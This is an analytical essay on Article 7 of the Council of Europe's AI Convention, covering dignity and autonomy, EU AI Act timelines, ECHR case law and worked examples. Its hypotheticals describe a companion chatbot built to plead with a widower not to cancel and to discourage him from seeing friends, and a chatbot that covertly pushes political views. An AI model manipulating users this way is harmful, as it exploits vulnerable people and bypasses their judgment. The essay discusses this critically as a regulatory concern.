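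The EU has postponed the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. If the Convention enters into force before December 2027, the EU will for a time have to rely on the Act's bans and on other legislation, such as data protection law.

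### One interview system, six employers

Suppose a company sells software that conducts job interviews by video. Applicants answer recorded questions, and the software scores their words and tone of voice and automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. A ministry and a supermarket chain buy the software in each of Norway, Ukraine and an EU country. Assume the Convention is in force for Norway, Ukraine and the EU.

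| | Ministry | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Article 7 applies | Article 7 applies because of Norway's declaration |
| EU country | Article 7 applies, mainly through the AI Act | Article 7 applies, mainly through the AI Act |
| Ukraine | Article 7 applies | Ukraine must address the risks through other appropriate measures |

Norway needs measures for both employers. The measures can differ because Norway can grade them by risk, but if asked about the supermarket, it could not reply that Article 7 concerns only the state. Norway does not indicate in its declaration which laws it would rely on.

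In the EU country, the ministry and the supermarket have largely the same duties, because the AI Act regulates public and private users of AI alike. The country has not signed the Convention itself, but EU law binds member states to agreements that the EU concludes. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Companies can sometimes avoid that classification by showing that their system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as this software does. From December 2027, both employers will have to tell applicants about their use of a high-risk system.

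The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so the software probably could not score applicants for enthusiasm. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions, with many exceptions, and could affect the automatic rejections.

In Ukraine, the obligation depends mostly on which employer uses the software. The ministry's use comes under Article 7, even if the software company runs the interviews for it. Ukraine must also address risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the supermarket's use, but guidance or a voluntary code might be enough. Ukraine is still bound by the ECHR, so it could not ignore a violation of applicants' rights. If the supermarket's applicants found the interview demeaning but suffered no such violation, the AI Convention might not require Ukraine to do anything.

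### Is the duty too flexible to bind?

A critic could argue that Article 7 is binding in name only. Each Party chooses its own measures, can rely on laws it already has and judges the risks for itself. The Convention gives no court the power to correct a Party's choices. A government could change nothing and simply cite its constitution's clause on dignity in a report every few years.

The drafters maintain that the duty is binding, though the means of fulfilling it vary. The negotiating states had different legal systems, and people use AI in so many contexts that a detailed rule might suit some and not others. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters add that they expect Parties that do not yet apply the principles to private actors to develop their approaches over time. In 2020, CAHAI had given more practical reasons for choosing a framework convention, which were that detailed duties might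 be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and more states would join a framework convention.

Stoyanova partly supports the drafters. She concludes from the drafts that the negotiators reduced protection, but she denies that abstract duties are necessarily weak. Companies can argue over whether their system belongs in one of the AI Act's detailed risk categories, whereas the Convention has no such categories, so its general duties apply to any system within its scope. She adds that Article 7 could influence how courts interpret existing human rights, possibly including a right in some contexts not to deal with an AI system.

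Her argument responds well to the charge that Article 7 covers too little. It is less convincing on enforcement, because a broad duty is of limited use if nobody can establish a breach. A Party would clearly violate Article 7 if it had no measures on dignity or autonomy that applied to its own authorities' use of AI, or if it repealed the only ones it had. But most disputes would concern measures that achieve little, and in those a government could defend almost any choice that followed a serious assessment of the risks.

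## How dignity and autonomy are interpreted

Whether a government's measures satisfy Article 7 depends partly on what "human dignity" and "individual autonomy" mean. No international court is responsible for deciding this, so lawyers have to work it out from the drafters' commentary and older human rights law.

### Who may interpret Article 7

Each Party interprets Article 7 when it chooses its measures, and its courts may do so later. Both should follow the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the general rule in Article 31 of that convention, they start in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, Article 32 lets them consult the preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty.

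The ordinary meaning of "dignity" gives little guidance, since in everyday English the word can refer to anything from a calm manner to a person's moral worth. The obvious next source is the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which carries some weight, although it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova argues that a lawyer can treat the report as part of the treaty's context or as a supplementary means of interpretation, because states negotiated and adopted it together with the text.

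Interpreters also have few alternatives to the report. In 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly asked for the preparatory papers of Council of Europe treaties to be made public. The Committee of Ministers refused because the experts' papers were confidential, but it agreed to publish reports that would explain each treaty without revealing what any delegation had argued. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat about the AI Convention in 2025, it told her that states' positions were not public. She could compare the published drafts but could not find out why states preferred one wording to another.

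Once the Convention is in force, Article 23 will allow the Conference of the Parties to recommend interpretations of particular terms. The Conference could, for example, advise governments on what dignity requires of companion chatbots, though its members would be the governments whose measures were in question.

### What the drafters meant

In its three paragraphs on Article 7, the Explanatory Report says that AI activities should not lead to the "dehumanization" of individuals. It doesn't define the word, but it adds that dignity concerns how people should be treated whatever their background, and requires acknowledging the complexity of human identity, experience, values and emotions. A border agency that judged asylum seekers' honesty solely from their facial movements would probably fall short of this requirement, because it would ignore almost everything they had to say.

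AI also should not reduce people to "mere data points". Any AI system that handles information about people represents them as data, so the objection must be to treating them only as data. For example, a hospital can use a program that represents a patient as forty measurements, as long as a doctor also listens to the patient.

AI activities should not undermine people's agency. In their commentary on Article 5, the drafters describe agency and influence (the capacity to affect decisions made on one's behalf) as assumptions on which democracy rests. They say that Article 7 refers to these assumptions, although it mentions neither. They probably regarded agency as part of "individual autonomy". In a footnote on human oversight under Article 8, they note an "important link" between oversight and human agency. If officials cannot question or overrule a system, they lose some of their agency,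 and the people who depend on them lose influence.

The drafters' most unusual concern is that people might "anthropomorphise" AI, or treat it as human, in a way that interferes with human dignity. Most products, such as a satnav with a friendly voice, don't interfere with dignity, so the concern doesn't apply to them. But the drafters don't explain whose dignity they mean. It may be the user's, which suffers if a company deceives or exploits the user, or it may be everyone's, on the theory that presenting software as a person diminishes what it means to be one. On the second view, a product could be objectionable even if it deceived nobody.

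The drafters describe individual autonomy as "one important aspect of human dignity". It includes making choices without coercion and living freely. They add that autonomy requires that people have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives.

Taken literally, this standard is very demanding. Job applicants have no control over whether an employer uses AI to read their applications, and the Convention does not give them any. Stoyanova points out that the drafters do not mention any possibility of refusing a public authority's AI-assisted decision. A more realistic reading is that people should keep a real say in how AI affects them, and that AI should not leave them with less freedom than they had before.

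The drafters considered the reference to autonomy particularly appropriate because of AI's "capacity … for imitation and manipulation". They also took into account a 2019 declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms. Manipulation is therefore a central concern of Article 7, even though the negotiators removed the word from the article.

### Dignity and autonomy in the European Court

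The main text of the ECHR does not mention dignity. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless described respect for human dignity and freedom as the very essence of the ECHR in *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), where it upheld a man's conviction for raping his wife. It repeated the point in *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), when it ruled that the British authorities had violated a transgender woman's rights by refusing to recognise her gender in law. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the Court relied on dignity to hold that a police officer's slap can be degrading treatment even if it causes no serious injury.

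Each of these cases concerned another right: the ban on retrospective punishment, respect for private life, or freedom from degrading treatment. During the Council of Europe's preparatory talks in 2021, Russia observed that the Court never calls dignity a separate right and uses it to decide whether a state has violated another right. This accurately describes these judgments.

Autonomy has a clearer basis in Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a woman with a fatal illness wanted a guarantee that her husband would not be prosecuted for helping her to die. The Court called personal autonomy an important principle for interpreting the ECHR but ruled against her, because the state could restrict assisted suicide to protect vulnerable people. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this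 judgment alongside Article 7 of the AI Convention.

The handbook also notes that the Court has not yet ruled directly on AI. The closest cases include *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester.

### Could Article 7 shape human rights law?

Stoyanova argues that human rights treaties are general, and that courts have yet to work out what these treaties require of states when public bodies or companies use AI. She thinks Article 7 could help fill this gap. The European Court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the ECHR, so it could consult Article 7 when deciding, for example, whether an automated decision respected someone's private life. She thinks this could even lead to a right to refuse AI in some contexts.

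The Explanatory Report seems to reject the idea in paragraph 13, which states that no provision of the Convention is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. But the Court would be interpreting the ECHR, which it has long read in the light of present-day conditions. In *Goodwin*, for example, it applied the existing right to private life to a problem that the ECHR's drafters had probably not considered. The Court could use Article 7 in the same way without contradicting paragraph 13.

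A right to refuse AI would be a much bigger step. The states that negotiated the Convention never put a general opt-out into a published draft, and they removed the narrower option of dealing with a human. A judge would find little evidence in that history of European agreement on such a right. Article 7 better supports smaller steps, such as requiring an authority to listen to someone before acting on an algorithm's prediction about them.

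The drafters kept the Convention's principles general partly because each Party already had detailed human rights law, while Stoyanova hopes the principles will make human rights law more specific, which is somewhat circular. She expects the two to develop together. This is plausible, but a court will first have to decide a concrete case. Even then, Canada and Japan would not have to follow the European Court if they joined the Convention.

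### Can dignity override a person's own choice?

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working in discotheques, where customers threw him short distances onto an air bed. He wore protective clothing and wanted the job. When the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the events, Wackenheim challenged the order and won in the local administrative court. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed the decision. It held that respect for human dignity was part of public order, so a mayor could ban the activity even if it posed no particular local problem.

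Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He argued that the ban had left him unemployed and that dignity consists in having a job. His lawyer asked whether mayors would now become "censors of public morality". The Committee found no violation in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that public order could include considerations of dignity.

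The essay *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a conflict between a view of human rights centred on dignity and one centred on agency. The Committee did not properly decide that conflict, because it ruled only on discrimination and refused to consider Wackenheim's claim about private life, which he had not raised in the French courts. The decision therefore shows that a state may sometimes restrict a willing adult's choice in the name of dignity, but not that it must do so, or how much weight the adult's autonomy deserves.

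The Explanatory Report treats autonomy as part of dignity, which makes it harder to set the two against each other. A government that overrides a competent adult's decision in order to protect that person's dignity also harms their dignity in another respect, and should have a good reason for doing so. But autonomy does not always outweigh the other parts of dignity, so the drafters' view doesn't rule out every such restriction.

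Dignity can also support a person's choice. In *Lăcătuş v. Switzerland* (2021), another case cited in the Council of Europe's handbook, Geneva authorities had fined a very poor Roma woman for begging and then jailed her for five days because she could not pay. The European Court ruled in her favour, holding that she had a right, inherent in human dignity, to convey her plight and try to meet her basic needs by begging.

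### A companion chatbot that seems human

Suppose a widower pays for a companion chatbot. He knows it is software, but he has asked it to use a human name, remember his birthday and tell him it missed him.

If Article 7 protects only the user's dignity, the widower's arrangement is probably acceptable, because he has not been deceived and chose the imitation himself. If the article also protects a general idea of what it means to be human, a government could argue for restrictions and might cite *Wackenheim*. The comparison is weak, however, because France defended its ban on dwarf tossing in that case partly by arguing that it was a public activity and had little to do with private life. The widower's conversations take place at home and concern his grief and friendships, so his claim to autonomy is much stronger.

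The answer changes if the company designed the chatbot to beg him not to cancel his subscription or to discourage him from seeing friends. He agreed to a pleasant fiction, but not to having it used against him. A sensible measure would prohibit those tactics and still allow the human name. It could also require an easy way to make the chatbot less humanlike, which would give him some of the control that the drafters describe.

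### A benefits system that scores claimants

A welfare office's fraud-scoring program raises a different problem, because claimants who need the money cannot avoid it. Even so, scoring people does not by itself reduce them to data points.

Officials have always used categories, and a consistent score may protect some claimants from a prejudiced caseworker. The problem arises when officials rely on the score instead of paying attention to the person. Suppose the program flags a woman because she has moved house four times in a year, and an official suspends her payments without asking why she moved. She was escaping a violent partner. Even if the score is statistically accurate for people who move often, the office has failed to treat her as someone with a history of her own.

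On this reading, Article 7 calls for an official who can hear the affected person's explanation and depart from the score. The Convention does not contain a right to human review, but the Council of Europe's handbook cites the drafters' view that procedural safeguards should include human oversight when AI substantially informs a decision affecting human rights. Such oversight would offer little protection if the official approved every score within ten seconds.

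Courts can reach similar results without relying on Article 7. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to identify people at risk of committing benefits fraud or other fraud. The court found that the law behind the system violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent enough. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of a national court developing human rights law ahead of the European Court.

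### A chatbot that changes political views

AI can be very persuasive about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

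The human persuaders included elite debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching that included practice against the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
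| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also describes sizeable effects on political behaviour. The effects on donations and political behaviour both matter for agency, which includes acting on an opinion as well as forming one.

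An AI that changes someone's mind does not necessarily undermine their agency. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can weigh and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their fears. The Convention defines neither term, but some such distinction is necessary, because otherwise every good argument would threaten autonomy. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate information about housing policy may even strengthen the voter's agency. If it invents the information, the voter has much less to base a judgment on.

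Secrecy makes the distinction harder to draw. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues, while a simple label had only a small effect. The researchers had selected issues on which AI had been persuasive before, but part of the chatbot's influence evidently depended on people not knowing its purpose.

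Suppose that one chatbot openly argues for an economic policy and changes many minds, while another argues for it covertly, whenever the topic comes up, and changes few. Article 7 suggests that regulators should worry more about the covert chatbot, even though it has the smaller effect. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can argue back, look for other sources or end the conversation. Users of the covert chatbot would not have that opportunity, and a company that tried to persuade its customers covertly would show them little respect even if it failed. Open persuasion on a massive scale could still distort an election, but that falls more naturally under Article 5, on democratic processes.

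### Is dignity too vague?

Critics can point out that both sides in *Wackenheim* appealed to dignity and reached opposite conclusions. If the concept can support both a ban and the complaint against it, officials may use it to enforce their own tastes. Some participants in the Council of Europe's 2021 talks had a similar worry. According to the minutes, drafters needed to avoid vague provisions and "stick to legal concepts, rather than philosophical notions".

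People who disagree about what dignity means can still agree that a police officer should not slap a detainee. Courts also routinely give meaning to broad terms. "Degrading treatment" was vague when states adopted the ECHR in 1950, and decades of judgments have made it much clearer. Article 7 is less likely to become clearer in this way, because no court will hear a steady stream of cases under the AI Convention.

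The drafters defend the broad wording by saying they wrote the principles for rapidly changing contexts. A precise rule about chatbots written in 2024 might already be out of date. Article 7 is also addressed to states, so a company does not have to guess what dignity means in order to obey the treaty. Its government can turn the principle into specific rules, such as a ban on companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave.

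This is a good answer when a government uses dignity to protect people from others, as in the benefits case, but it is less reassuring when the government uses dignity to restrict what adults choose for themselves. The vagueness of the word then gives officials more power, and they should have to identify a definite harm, such as deception or exploitation, before they overrule the person they claim to protect.
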